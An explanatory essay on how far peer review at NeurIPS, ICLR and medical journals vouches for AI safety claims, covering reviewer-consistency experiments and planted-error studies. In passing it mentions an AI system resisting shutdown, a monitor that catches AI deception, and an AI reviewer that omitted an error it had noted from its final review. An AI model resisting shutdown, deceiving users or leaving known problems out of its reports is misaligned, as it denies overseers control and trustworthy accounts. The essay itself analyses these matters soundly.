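# What peer review can and cannot certify about AI risk arguments and safety claims

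## What peer review is and what it would mean to certify a claim

Peer review is the assessment of a piece of work by people competent in its field, called reviewers, usually anonymously and before publication. Journals rely on reviewers when choosing which papers to publish, and funding agencies do so when choosing which projects to fund.

Some researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, and AI companies publish claims about how safe their systems are. Most readers cannot check either kind of claim themselves, and they are often told to trust what has passed peer review and discount what has not. Whether this is good advice depends on what reviewers do with a paper and which part of a claim their approval covers.

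### From submission to decision

At a journal, the whole process takes between three months and a year, according to the researcher Dan Elton in *A Defense of Peer Review*. An editor reads the submission and either rejects it immediately (a "desk rejection", which accounts for most rejections) or sends it to reviewers. The reviewers write reports, and the authors respond and revise the paper. This happens at least once before the editor makes a decision, giving the reports a lot of weight but not bound by them. At most journals, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it.

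By contrast, researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, publish mainly at conferences, which review all submissions in one batch on a fixed schedule. Two of the largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) lists May 6 as the deadline for full papers and September 24 as the scheduled date for decisions.

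Authors first remove their names from the paper, so that neither side knows the other's identity. Reviewers then bid for the submissions they would like to read, and software combines the bids with a score for how well each reviewer's profile matches each paper. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) reports that ICLR also takes into account recommendations from area chairs, the usually more experienced researchers who each oversee the reviews for a batch of papers. Friends can abuse bidding by bidding for each other's work, so the NeurIPS organisers relied on bids less in 2025, as they explain in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

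NeurIPS (2026) gave reviewers about four weeks, from May 29 to June 25, for both its datasets track and its main track. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes a review form on which reviewers write about a paper's strengths and weaknesses, then score its quality, clarity, significance and originality from one to four, the paper overall from one to six, and their own confidence from one to five. A confidence score of three means that the reviewer is "fairly confident" and that "Math/other details were not carefully checked." Only a five includes a statement that the reviewer checked them carefully.

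Authors saw their reviews on July 22 and had until July 27 to reply, in at most 10,000 characters per review. They could mention new results but could not submit a revised paper, a large difference from journal review. Authors, reviewers and the area chair then discussed the paper for a week, and the reviewers and area chair continued for another week without the authors. The area chair then recommended acceptance or rejection and discussed the recommendation with a senior area chair.

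Reviewers' scores inform this decision but don't determine it. In 2025, NeurIPS area chairs argued for accepting some papers that reviewers disliked, and often succeeded. Other area chairs rejected highly rated papers after finding serious problems that the reviewers had missed. The organisers also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, while staying silent or critical in private.

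That year the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5%. ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 at its latest meeting, or 27.4% (ICLR, 2026). But authors withdrew 5,042 of the ICLR submissions, many presumably after reading their reviews. ICLR accepted about 39% of the papers that stayed in until a decision.

### What reviewers see, and for how long

A reviewer sees a document, which at NeurIPS consists of nine pages of main text plus references, a checklist and any appendices. The organisers encourage authors to attach code and data, but reviewers do not have to read supplementary material. According to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), ICLR does not rerun the experiments in papers that report benchmark results. Reviewing papers without rerunning the experiments is normal across the sciences. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes reviewers as judging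 plausibility, rigour and coherence from indirect signals, such as the choice of method and the fit with existing knowledge, rather than by replicating or reanalysing the results.

Reviewers usually do not see the raw data, the failed runs, the AI model if a company has kept it private, or the discussions in which the authors rejected other interpretations of the result. They can ask for code or another experiment during the reply period, but the NeurIPS handbook includes a reminder that authors may not have the computing power to run one in time.

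*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) allows two hours for a proper review, which is a working figure for its simulation of conference review and not a measurement. NeurIPS received 30,709 papers in 2026. At three reviews per paper, that comes to six hours a paper and about 184,000 hours in all, or 92 years of researchers' working time. Even if a proper review took four hours, each paper would get about a day and a half of expert attention.

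Reviewers fit this around their own research. At ICLR, 18,054 of them wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. Most receive no pay, and some review only because the conference requires it of people who submit. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of a conference track for refutations, points out that even a keen reviewer has only several weeks, while finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer. (The same paper calls conference review time-tested and offers no more reliable way of vetting so many papers on a deadline.)

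It has also become less clear whether people or AI models are reviewing the papers. In 2026, ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had marked as wholly AI-written. NeurIPS planned an experiment for the same year in which reviewers could use an approved AI model on some of their papers and none on the others.

### How review became normal

Elton traces peer review to *Philosophical Transactions*, the first scientific journal, founded in 1665, whose editor passed submissions to the Council of the Royal Society for its members to read and vote on. Outside review was not rare in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but it did not become mainstream until the 1950s. *Nature* began requiring it only in 1973, and the medical journal *The Lancet* in 1976. Boudreau similarly finds that much of what now seems standard, such as scoring forms and double-blind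 assessment, spread through many fields only in recent decades.

Growth in government funding explains much of the change. By Elton's account, US government funding for science grew 25-fold between 1948 and 1953. The numbers of scientists and papers grew too, until editors could no longer keep up and turned to outsiders for help in choosing what to publish. Congress then began to question how the money was being spent. Members accused the National Science Foundation, the government's funder of basic research, of making grants in secret, and one congressman, John Conlan of Arizona, wanted Congress to control the grants directly. Hearings in 1975 instead helped establish that researchers in each field would judge the proposals. Elton, crediting the historian Melinda Baldwin, says this settlement also helped make review a core practice at journals.

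Peer review spread as a way to ration journal pages and defend budgets at least as much as to catch mistakes. That history doesn't make it bad at catching mistakes, but it does mean that a venue may reject a paper for reasons unrelated to whether the paper is right.

### Four things acceptance might certify

Suppose a conference accepts a paper reporting that a new monitoring tool catches 95% of an AI model's attempts to deceive its users. What has the conference vouched for?

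1. The work is interesting. Deception by AI models matters, and nobody has built this tool before.
2. The paper has no obvious error. The percentages add up, and the authors compared their tool with the usual alternatives.
3. The reasoning is sound. The tests really do support the claim, at the strength with which the authors state it.
4. The conclusion is true. The tool does catch 95% of such attempts when people use it.

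Careful reasoning from bad data can lead to a false conclusion, and a paper can reach a true conclusion despite sloppy work. The monitoring paper could also be right about the model it tested and wrong about every model released since.

NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) cover the first three items on the list. Two of the four scored qualities, originality and significance (will others use or build on the ideas?), are about interest. Quality is about whether the work is technically sound and its claims well supported, which covers both obvious errors and the reasoning. Clarity is partly a matter of style, though the guidelines also treat it as giving an expert enough information to reproduce the results. The form has no box for whether the conclusion is true, which is reasonable because a reviewer with six hours, let alone two, could seldom determine that.

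Experiments can measure how well reviewers do on the items they can judge. Boudreau gathered 52 published studies that tested changes inside working review systems. He concludes that review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking the good work that remains, and that the evidence does not support calling it highly ineffective. This gives some support for reading acceptance as "no obvious error". But the studies had no independent measure of true scientific quality to compare reviewers against, so they cannot establish the fourth item. Other researchers have given the same papers to two committees, which often disagreed, or planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers caught.

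### Theorems, experiments, conceptual arguments and safety cases

What a reviewer can check also depends on the kind of work. A theorem is in principle the easiest to check, because the whole proof is on the page and a patient reader can go through it line by line. But a correct proof doesn't establish that its definitions fit real AI systems. An experiment studies a real system, but the reviewer reads only a description of what happened and has to take the measurements on trust.

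A conceptual argument is one whose conclusion rests mainly on reasoning from premises about AI, not on an experiment or a proof alone. For example, an AI system with a long-term goal cannot reach that goal once someone switches it off, so a capable system with almost any such goal will have a reason to resist. As with a theorem, reviewers can see the whole argument in the paper. But there is no agreed procedure for checking its premises, such as the assumption that future systems will have long-term goals, and two reviewers can read with equal care and still reach opposite conclusions.

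A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An AI developer might argue that its model cannot do the most dangerous things, that its tests would have shown it if the model could, and that its safeguards cover the remaining risks. A risk report is a similar document in which an AI company publishes its argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Readers of these documents want assurance, meaning justified confidence in a safety claim that someone other than the claimant can rely on, and a careful or interesting document may not provide it. Most of the evidence is inside the company, so a reviewer who gets only the text is poorly placed to judge the claim.

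These kinds of work tend to appear in different places. Experiments and theorems about AI safety go mostly to machine-learning conferences. Nearly everything also comes out as a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review. The preprint server arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). NeurIPS lets authors post preprints while their papers are under review, so a paper described as "not peer-reviewed" quite often just hasn't been reviewed yet.

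Conceptual arguments are more scattered, appearing in philosophy journals, preprints and online forums. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* is an older post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Its author complained that some well-known papers in the field were hard to place at conferences, and that conference reviewers would probably judge such work by its short-term use to machine learning. The deepest criticism at the time took place in private shared documents, so experts had read some unreviewed work closely, but outside readers could not see that they had.

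Conferences have since made some room for argument. NeurIPS (2025) ran a pilot track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a result. It accepted 40 of 496 submissions, about 8%. The organisers wanted papers that would start a public discussion, and said that some excellent, technically strong papers did not fit. But companies usually publish safety cases and risk reports on their own websites, with no editor or area chair involved.

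### How much acceptance should move a reader

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is sound than if it is flawed. Here the evidence is the paper's acceptance, and "sound" means that the paper's reasoning holds up, the third item on the list above.

Suppose that a venue accepts 40% of sound papers and 15% of flawed ones. Both numbers are invented. The likelihood ratio is then 40 / 15, or about 2.7. To use it, a reader takes the odds that the paper is sound before hearing about the acceptance and multiplies:

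odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a reader starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1), acceptance raises the odds to about 2.7 to 1, or about 73%. A more doubtful reader who starts at 20% (1 to 4) ends up at 40%. Rejection has a smaller effect. The venue rejects 60% of sound papers and 85% of flawed ones, a ratio of about 0.7, so the reader who starts at 50% drops to about 41%.

A venue's acceptance rate is a poor guide to this ratio. If half of all submissions are sound, the invented venue accepts 27.5% of what it receives, almost exactly ICLR's real rate. A venue that accepted 30% of sound papers and 25% of flawed ones would also accept 27.5%, but its ratio would be only 1.2. Accepting fewer papers does not by itself raise the ratio. If the first venue rejected half of the sound papers and half of the flawed papers it now accepts because they were dull, it would accept 20% of sound papers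 and 7.5% of flawed ones, and the ratio would still be about 2.7.

People disagree about how large the real ratio is, and so about how far to trust review, and there is no reason to expect the ratio to be the same for every kind of paper. It depends on whether a reviewer could notice the flaw. If an experiment went wrong in a way that left no trace in the text, reviewers would accept the flawed version as often as the sound one. The ratio would then be 1, and the reader who started at 50% should stay there.

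## Two committees for the same papers: the NeurIPS experiments

Measuring a conference's likelihood ratio directly requires already knowing which submissions are sound. Organisers can more easily measure how much a decision depends on which reviewers a paper gets, by sending the same paper to two separate groups of reviewers and comparing their decisions. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021.

### The 2014 experiment

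Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired NeurIPS in 2014, when it received 1,678 submissions. They picked 170 at random and had two independent committees review each one. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but placed some people by hand so that both committees had experts in every area (Lawrence, 2024, in the talk *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*). Before reviewing began, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%.

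Four papers dropped out along the way. These are the results for the other 166, next to what two committees would produce if each accepted a quarter of the papers at random:

| | Actual papers | Expected by luck (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 10 |
| Accepted by one committee only | 43 | 62 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 93 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, so even the random committees would disagree on only 37.5%. The real committees cut that by a bit less than a third.

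The result looks worse when only accepted papers are considered. One committee accepted 44 papers and the other 43, with 22 in common. A paper accepted by one committee therefore had about a 50% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with one in four if the committees had chosen at random. A paper rejected by one committee had a 17.5% chance of being accepted by the other. Because the sample is small, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives a plausible range of about 38% to 64% for the 50% figure.

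### The 2021 repeat

By 2021 NeurIPS was receiving more than 9,000 papers a year, and many researchers complained that growth had made its decisions more random. That year's chairs repeated the experiment to test this. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they again chose a tenth of the papers at random, gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split these area chairs and reviewers at random into two committees. The committees did not know about the experiment. Authors learned of it just before their reviews arrived, with instructions to answer each set separately.

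Of the 882 papers still under consideration when the reviews were released, both committees accepted 99, only one committee accepted 203, and neither accepted 462. Authors withdrew the remaining 118. The committees therefore disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% expected by chance. When one committee accepted a paper, there was a 50.6% chance that the other had rejected it, so about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the process. A paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. These results are close to those from 2014, which counts against the complaint about growth.

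Many of the 203 disagreements were over close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that could go up or down a level, and the disagreement rate falls to 16% if these close calls count as agreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two committees reached opposite decisions.

One weakness of the experiment was that some authors put their effort into whichever copy had the better reviews, and in 50 cases they replied only to that copy's reviewers. This alone could make the committees disagree. But only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so complete neglect of one copy can't explain many of the 203 split decisions. Smaller differences in effort might explain some others.

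### Why a stricter conference would be more arbitrary

The committees also disagreed about which papers were best, so a conference probably couldn't fix this by accepting only the top papers. NeurIPS selects a few of its accepted papers for talks or "spotlights", while the rest appear only as posters. In 2021 one committee chose 25 spotlights and the other chose 23. According to the chairs' first report, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (2021), each committee rejected 13 of the other's spotlights outright. They agreed on three. Between them, the committees chose six papers for talks and agreed on none, though the other committee accepted each of the six as a poster.

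Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out what would have happened with a higher or lower bar:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Same figure by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except posters marked as possible rejections | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
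| Actual decisions plus rejections marked as possible posters | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since two committees that each pick 3% of papers at random will almost never pick the same ones. Comparing the results with chance corrects for this. The actual decisions improved on chance by 35%, but the selection of talks and spotlights improved on it by only 8%. Lowering the threshold for acceptance leaves the improvement at 35%.

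This is probably because there are few outstanding papers and many good ones. As the bar rises, a larger share of the papers above it are only just above it, where one reviewer's mood can decide the outcome. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) gives a related warning about grant review. It compares another group's finding of zero agreement among reviewers of top-quality proposals with data from the full range of submissions. Reviewers who can tell a good proposal from a bad one may still disagree about which of two good ones is better.

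Spotlights are an imperfect test of a higher bar, because area chairs also consider whether a paper will interest a broad audience. But ranking papers by reviewers' scores alone produced a similar pattern. A "top 3%" label therefore adds much less information than it seems to.

### What the scores measured

Cortes and Lawrence went back to the 2014 data seven years later. They modelled each score as a sum of three parts:

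score = what reviewers share about the paper + how generous this reviewer is + everything else

In the slides for the 2024 talk, Lawrence gives the variances of the three parts as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Organisers can correct for generosity (0.24) by comparing a reviewer's scores across papers. "Everything else" then accounts for 1.27 of the remaining 2.55, or 50%, and Cortes and Lawrence call this portion subjective.

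The label "subjective" can mislead, because the leftover half includes special expertise, misreading and tiredness as well as taste, and the model can't separate them. A reviewer who was the only one to notice a fatal mistake would add to this half. The shared half isn't purely a measure of quality either, because reviewers can share a fashion or a blind spot.

They also checked whether review scores predicted citations. Among accepted papers, scores had essentially no correlation with citations seven years later (0.05). Among rejected papers, which they traced to wherever these eventually appeared, the correlation was weak. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones, which fits Boudreau's view that review is better for filtering than for ranking.

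The 0.05 correlation is limited evidence because the conference had already removed most of the low-scoring papers, and correlations shrink when only a narrow range of scores remains. In addition, citations measure attention, and a wrong paper can attract a lot of it.

### Newer evidence from ICLR

Running a conference's reviews twice is expensive, so nobody does it often. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, instead estimated the disagreement from ICLR's public records for 2017 to 2025, covering 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews. The method has three steps:

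1. Use the spread of scores on each paper to separate what reviewers agree on from noise. The shared part came to between 38% and 58% of the variation, depending on the year.
2. Use past decisions to work out how likely a paper is to get in with a given set of scores.
3. Simulate two new committees for every paper and count how often they reach different decisions.

With the number of reviewers that ICLR actually used each year, the simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers.

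Huang then compared the method with the NeurIPS experiments. Excluding withdrawn papers, the two real committees in 2021 disagreed on 26.6% of submissions. The simulation gave 24.0% with three reviewers per paper, which is compatible with that figure. With four, probably the right number for NeurIPS that year, it gave 21.9%, which is too low. This may be because ICLR's public scores date from after the discussion, when reviewers have read each other's reviews and moved closer together, so the model counts some of this conformity as real agreement about the paper. Area chairs may also add randomness of their own, and including it in the simulation raises the four-reviewer figure to 25.7%.

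The comparison would have ruled out a model whose reviewers were far too consistent, but not one whose reviewers were about twice as noisy as Huang's estimate. The estimate is a decent check that ICLR resembles NeurIPS, but it gives only a rough idea of the amount of noise.

Submissions grew about 24-fold over the period. If every committee had had two reviewers, disagreement would have risen by 0.62 percentage points a year. Most of this rise seems to come from authors withdrawing weak papers more often, which leaves a larger share of close calls. With the withdrawn papers included, the rise is 0.21 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero. Huang made several of the main choices in the analysis after seeing results, so the finding of no clear trend is tentative.

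A score may also mean different things in different parts of the field. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic and compared papers with the same average score. Among papers scoring about 5 out of 10, the average acceptance rate was 52.6% for the five most successful topics and 6.6% for the five least successful. This eightfold difference comes from comparing the extremes. Within 2026 alone, the typical gap between two topics at that score was about six percentage points.

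Chance could account for a lot of those six points. If two topics each had 80 papers at that score and the same true acceptance rate of 30%, their observed rates would typically differ by about five points by chance. Topic still helped predict acceptance after Xu and colleagues controlled for score and year, but in their strictest test the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.028). There is probably a real difference between areas, but it is probably much smaller than eightfold.

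A difference doesn't show unfairness either. Reviewers in one area may be harsher, in which case an area chair who accepts papers they scored 5 is correcting for it. Xu and colleagues complain that outsiders can't check whether this happens. A reader who compares the public scores of two papers from different areas has the same difficulty.

### Should reviewers agree in the first place?

So far, disagreement has looked like a defect. The philosopher Carole Lee argues that some of it is healthy. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, was responding to psychologists who treat peer review as a test, like an intelligence test, which ought to give the same result whoever marks it. By that standard review does terribly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, intelligence tests score above 0.9 and essay marking about 0.6. Grant reviewers in the studies Lee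 collected scored between 0.19 and 0.37, and the Rorschach inkblot test scores about 0.2. (NeurIPS is no exception: Huang's conversion of the 2021 results gives roughly 0.26 to 0.32 for a single reviewer.)

Lee replies that this comparison assumes every paper has one overall quality for reviewers to detect. Editors often choose reviewers because they know different things, and would learn less from two people certain to agree. A statistician may think a paper's analysis is poor while a specialist in its subject thinks its question is excellent, and both can be right.

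Her second argument draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who observed that scientists can all value accuracy and still disagree about which theory is more accurate. Similarly, reviewers can agree that novelty matters but disagree about whether a paper is novel, because they have different ideas about what to compare it with. Lee cites a study of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts in which two reviewers of the same paper rarely made the same criticism. They mostly wrote about different things rather than contradicting each other.

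A survey that the 2021 NeurIPS chairs ran alongside their experiment gives her some support. Co-authors ranked the papers they had written together. Although they had presumably read these papers carefully, they disagreed about which of two was better roughly a third of the time.

The argument about expertise, however, explains disagreement between two reviewers better than disagreement between two committees. If a paper needs a statistician and a subject specialist, each committee should have both, and their decisions should be fairly similar. When a random split puts both statisticians on one committee, the paper's acceptance depends on luck again, even if every reviewer did a good job. Lee accepts this drawback. She also says she is not claiming that review works as it should, and she leaves open how much of the disagreement is reasonable.

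### Interest or correctness?

Defenders of review can extend Lee's argument by suggesting that reviewers mostly agree about whether a paper is correct and disagree mainly about whether it is interesting. Acceptance would then be a lottery among sound papers, which would annoy authors but not harm readers who only want to know whether to believe the result.

Some evidence supports this. In 2014 reviewers also rated each paper's likely impact, and the two committees' ratings correlated at only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their main scores. But the impact rating had just two options, which tends to lower a correlation, and the main score was an overall verdict, not a measure of correctness. In both years the lowest possible score covered papers that were "trivial or wrong" (in 2014, also those already known), so we cannot tell from a score of 1 whether the reviewer thought the paper was wrong.

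Lee's own figures give this defence little support. She counts soundness among the things on which reviewers can reasonably differ, and the studies she collects do not consistently show more agreement about method than about other questions. Reviewers for one education journal agreed more about research design (0.23) than about significance (0.12), but reviewers for a leading psychology journal agreed less about design and analysis (0.19) than about importance (0.28). For Australian grants, agreement was about the same for methodology (0.15) and originality (0.17).

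The NeurIPS totals can't show whether reviewers catch flawed papers, because two very different imaginary conferences could both produce them. At the first, 46% of submissions are sound. Every committee recognizes and rejects all the flawed papers, then accepts about half of the sound ones according to taste. At the second, no reviewer ever notices a flaw. Every committee rejects the dull submissions and accepts about half of the interesting ones, which make up 46% of the total and may or may not be sound.

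Both conferences would accept about 23% of papers, and at both, two committees would disagree about 23% of the time, just as in 2021. But acceptance at the first conference proves that a paper is sound, while acceptance at the second has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of soundness. *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* (Löwe, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about mathematics, where agreement on correctness ought to be easiest to see. It argues that applying the standard measure of reviewer agreement to review data could not show whether mathematical knowledge is special.

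In 2021, the committees split on some papers because they were borderline and on others because only one committee had noticed a problem. The 2021 chairs asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the papers on which the committees had split, and received answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, including a spotlight, because of a flaw it considered fatal. For two more, the committees could not agree on whether the flaw was fatal.

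So committees catch serious errors, but they also miss some that a second committee would catch. Four or six papers out of 203 is a small number, but it includes only papers in which somebody found a flaw. If both committees missed the same mistake, the paper was recorded as a case of agreement.

For this reason, more agreement would not necessarily be an improvement. Lawrence concludes that inconsistent errors are better than consistent ones. If every committee had the same prejudice, a good paper with an unfashionable idea would be rejected everywhere, whereas today its authors can resubmit and hope for different reviewers, or perhaps for AI reviewers with different blind spots. The same randomness also gives a flawed paper more chances to be accepted.

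### A borderline AI safety paper

The chairs did not break down their results by topic, so applying them to AI safety means assuming that safety papers fare like other papers. Suppose the first section's paper on a monitoring tool with a 95% catch rate gets scores on both sides of the cutoff. Whatever the committee decides, another could easily have decided the opposite. Unless the area chair noticed something the reviewers missed, acceptance and rejection both have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so neither should change a reader's mind much.

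Rejection means more when every reviewer gives a low score. In 2021, both committees rejected about two-thirds of the papers, counting withdrawn papers as rejected. But even then, the reviewers may have found a paper dull rather than wrong. This is a particular risk for a safety paper that carefully tests an existing tool and proposes nothing new.

The written reviews are more useful than the decision. ICLR publishes them for every paper it reviews, and NeurIPS for accepted papers and for rejected ones whose authors agree. If a reviewer objects that the authors tested the monitoring tool on the same conversations they used to tune it, a reader can check this in the paper. If the objection is right, the 95% is unreliable even if the paper was accepted. If the only objection is that the tool resembles last year's, NeurIPS may well be right to reject the paper, but the reader has no new reason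 to doubt the 95%.

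## Papers with planted errors: what human and AI reviewers miss

If both NeurIPS committees missed the same mistake, that counted as agreement in the experiment. Journal editors have avoided this problem by planting mistakes in a paper, sending it to reviewers and counting how many of them the reviewers report.

### Three experiments at medical journals

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent a made-up manuscript to all 262 reviewers of the US journal Annals of Emergency Medicine. It described a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraines, and it contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who replied found about a third of the major errors. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of them, those who wanted revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. The results did not support the manuscript's conclusion, and 68% of the reviewers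 did not notice.

In an experiment published the same year, the BMJ, a British medical journal, tested whether anonymity affects reviews. Its editors planted eight weaknesses in a paper and received reports from 221 reviewers. Some did not know who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports. Reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average, and neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring signatures changed this significantly. But reviewers who did not know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection compared with those who did.

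The BMJ next tried training its reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of clinical trials, then sent the reports one at a time to about 600 of the reviewers. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, some got a package of exercises to do at home, and the rest got no training.

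| | No training | Workshop | Home exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in second paper (of nine) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in third paper (of nine) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejecting second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Trained reviewers found almost one more error than untrained reviewers in the second paper. By the third, months later, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. However, 91% of the home-exercise group still recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group, so training made reviewers harsher for longer than it helped them find more errors. Rejecting these papers was right, but nobody reviewed the original versions, without the planted errors, so we can't tell whether trained reviewers would have rejected those more often too.

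Other attempts to train reviewers have done no better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four trials with 616 reviewers and finds no effect on the quality of their reports, although the trials' results varied a lot. It also reports that the BMJ's reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper, close to the figure Arbuzov and colleagues assumed in their simulation of conference review.

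In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) examined what reviewers in the same trial had missed. Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. They were best at noticing a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, and often missed errors about the study's context.

### Were three flaws enough?

Richard Smith, who edited the BMJ during these experiments, became a well-known critic of peer review. In *Peer review* (2006), he writes that its defects are "easier to identify than its attributes."

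Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, thinks the experiments were unfair. She reviewed a BMJ paper with eight planted errors without knowing that it was a test. In letters by Greenhalgh and Wells to Times Higher Education, she recalls telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but the editors never asked her to. She suspects that many other reviewers also stopped once they had found fatal flaws. If so, a low count shows when reviewers stopped looking, not how many errors they could have found.

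Schroter and colleagues accept that this may have happened. It also fits the verdicts, since about three-quarters of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper after finding less than a quarter of its major errors. An editor deciding only whether to publish doesn't need to know about the other errors.

Reviewers who thought a paper worth publishing found even fewer errors than those who rejected it, though they had no reason to stop looking early. Fewer than 40% of the BMJ reviewers who didn't reject a paper noticed the biased assignment of patients, compared with over 60% of those who rejected it. Baxt's reviewers showed the same pattern.

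The missed errors matter most when a journal asks for revisions instead of rejecting the paper. Suppose three reviewers each independently find 29% of a paper's nine major errors. Together they find 64%, the authors fix those, and about three major errors remain in a paper that has passed peer review. In practice, more would probably remain, because reviewers tend to notice the same easy mistakes.

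Editors choose which errors to plant, so detection rates for natural errors could be quite different. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* describes an editorial that mentions 260 readers who missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. They were not appointed reviewers, but the figure gives no reason to think natural errors are easier to spot.

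### One error in a central claim

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a planted-error experiment at a leading AI conference between 2022 and 2024, with the organisers' cooperation. He describes it in the slides for *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review*, an evening session at NeurIPS 2025. His team wrote a paper and made three versions of it, each with one major error in what it presented as a key contribution. All the errors were in the main text, so reviewers could find them without reading an appendix. The versions went through the conference's normal review process and received 79 reviews.

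Greenhalgh's defence is weaker here because each version had only one planted error, which affected a central claim. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in papers, cites the part on such experiments in Shah's survey of peer review as evidence that experts can miss major errors and still recommend acceptance. But Shah warns against generalising from the conference experiment because all 79 reviews were of versions of a single paper.

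He also gave the three versions to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. It found one error consistently, another only sometimes and after some steering, and the third never. In *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Shah and Ryan Liu then tested GPT-4 on very short papers written for the purpose. Some had mathematical mistakes and others faulty reasoning, such as a wrong conclusion drawn from Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in every subgroup reverses when the groups are combined. GPT-4 caught the error in about half of the papers.

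### AI reviewers since then

Newer models do much better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and to two commercial reviewing tools. The models found his first set of errors too easily for the test to be useful, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information readers would need, such as how a study calculated its main measure.

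The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors and cost about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that it had reported every measure and exclusion. Without it, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that worked, but no system raised this possibility.

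The 71% isn't directly comparable to the BMJ reviewers' 29%, because the papers and errors were different and Litvak didn't test any humans. GPT-5.5 also wrote 512 comments on the 10 papers, about 51 each, which is more than any human reviewer writes. Of these comments, 441 were about something other than a planted error. Some must have been about real problems in the original papers and some must have been wrong, but Litvak didn't check how many.

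Other tests have given very different results. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) covers 180 errors planted in machine-learning papers. Given structured instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 91% of the mathematical errors and 84% of the more general ones. Two open models tuned for reviewing machine-learning papers caught less than 3%, so learning to imitate reviews apparently doesn't teach a model to find errors.

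*ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one logical error each, and the best system caught only 27% of the errors. That system ran on a far smaller model than GPT-5.5, which probably explains part of the difference. The test also counted an error as caught only if the finished review listed it as a weakness. In some cases the system had written the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. Human reviewers may also leave out errors they notice, and a planted-error experiment would record these as misses.

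### Errors that nobody planted

Finding real errors in published papers is a harder test, because someone has to check each suspected error. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, calculations and tables, and excluded matters of judgement such as novelty. Human experts checked 316 of the suspected mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%).

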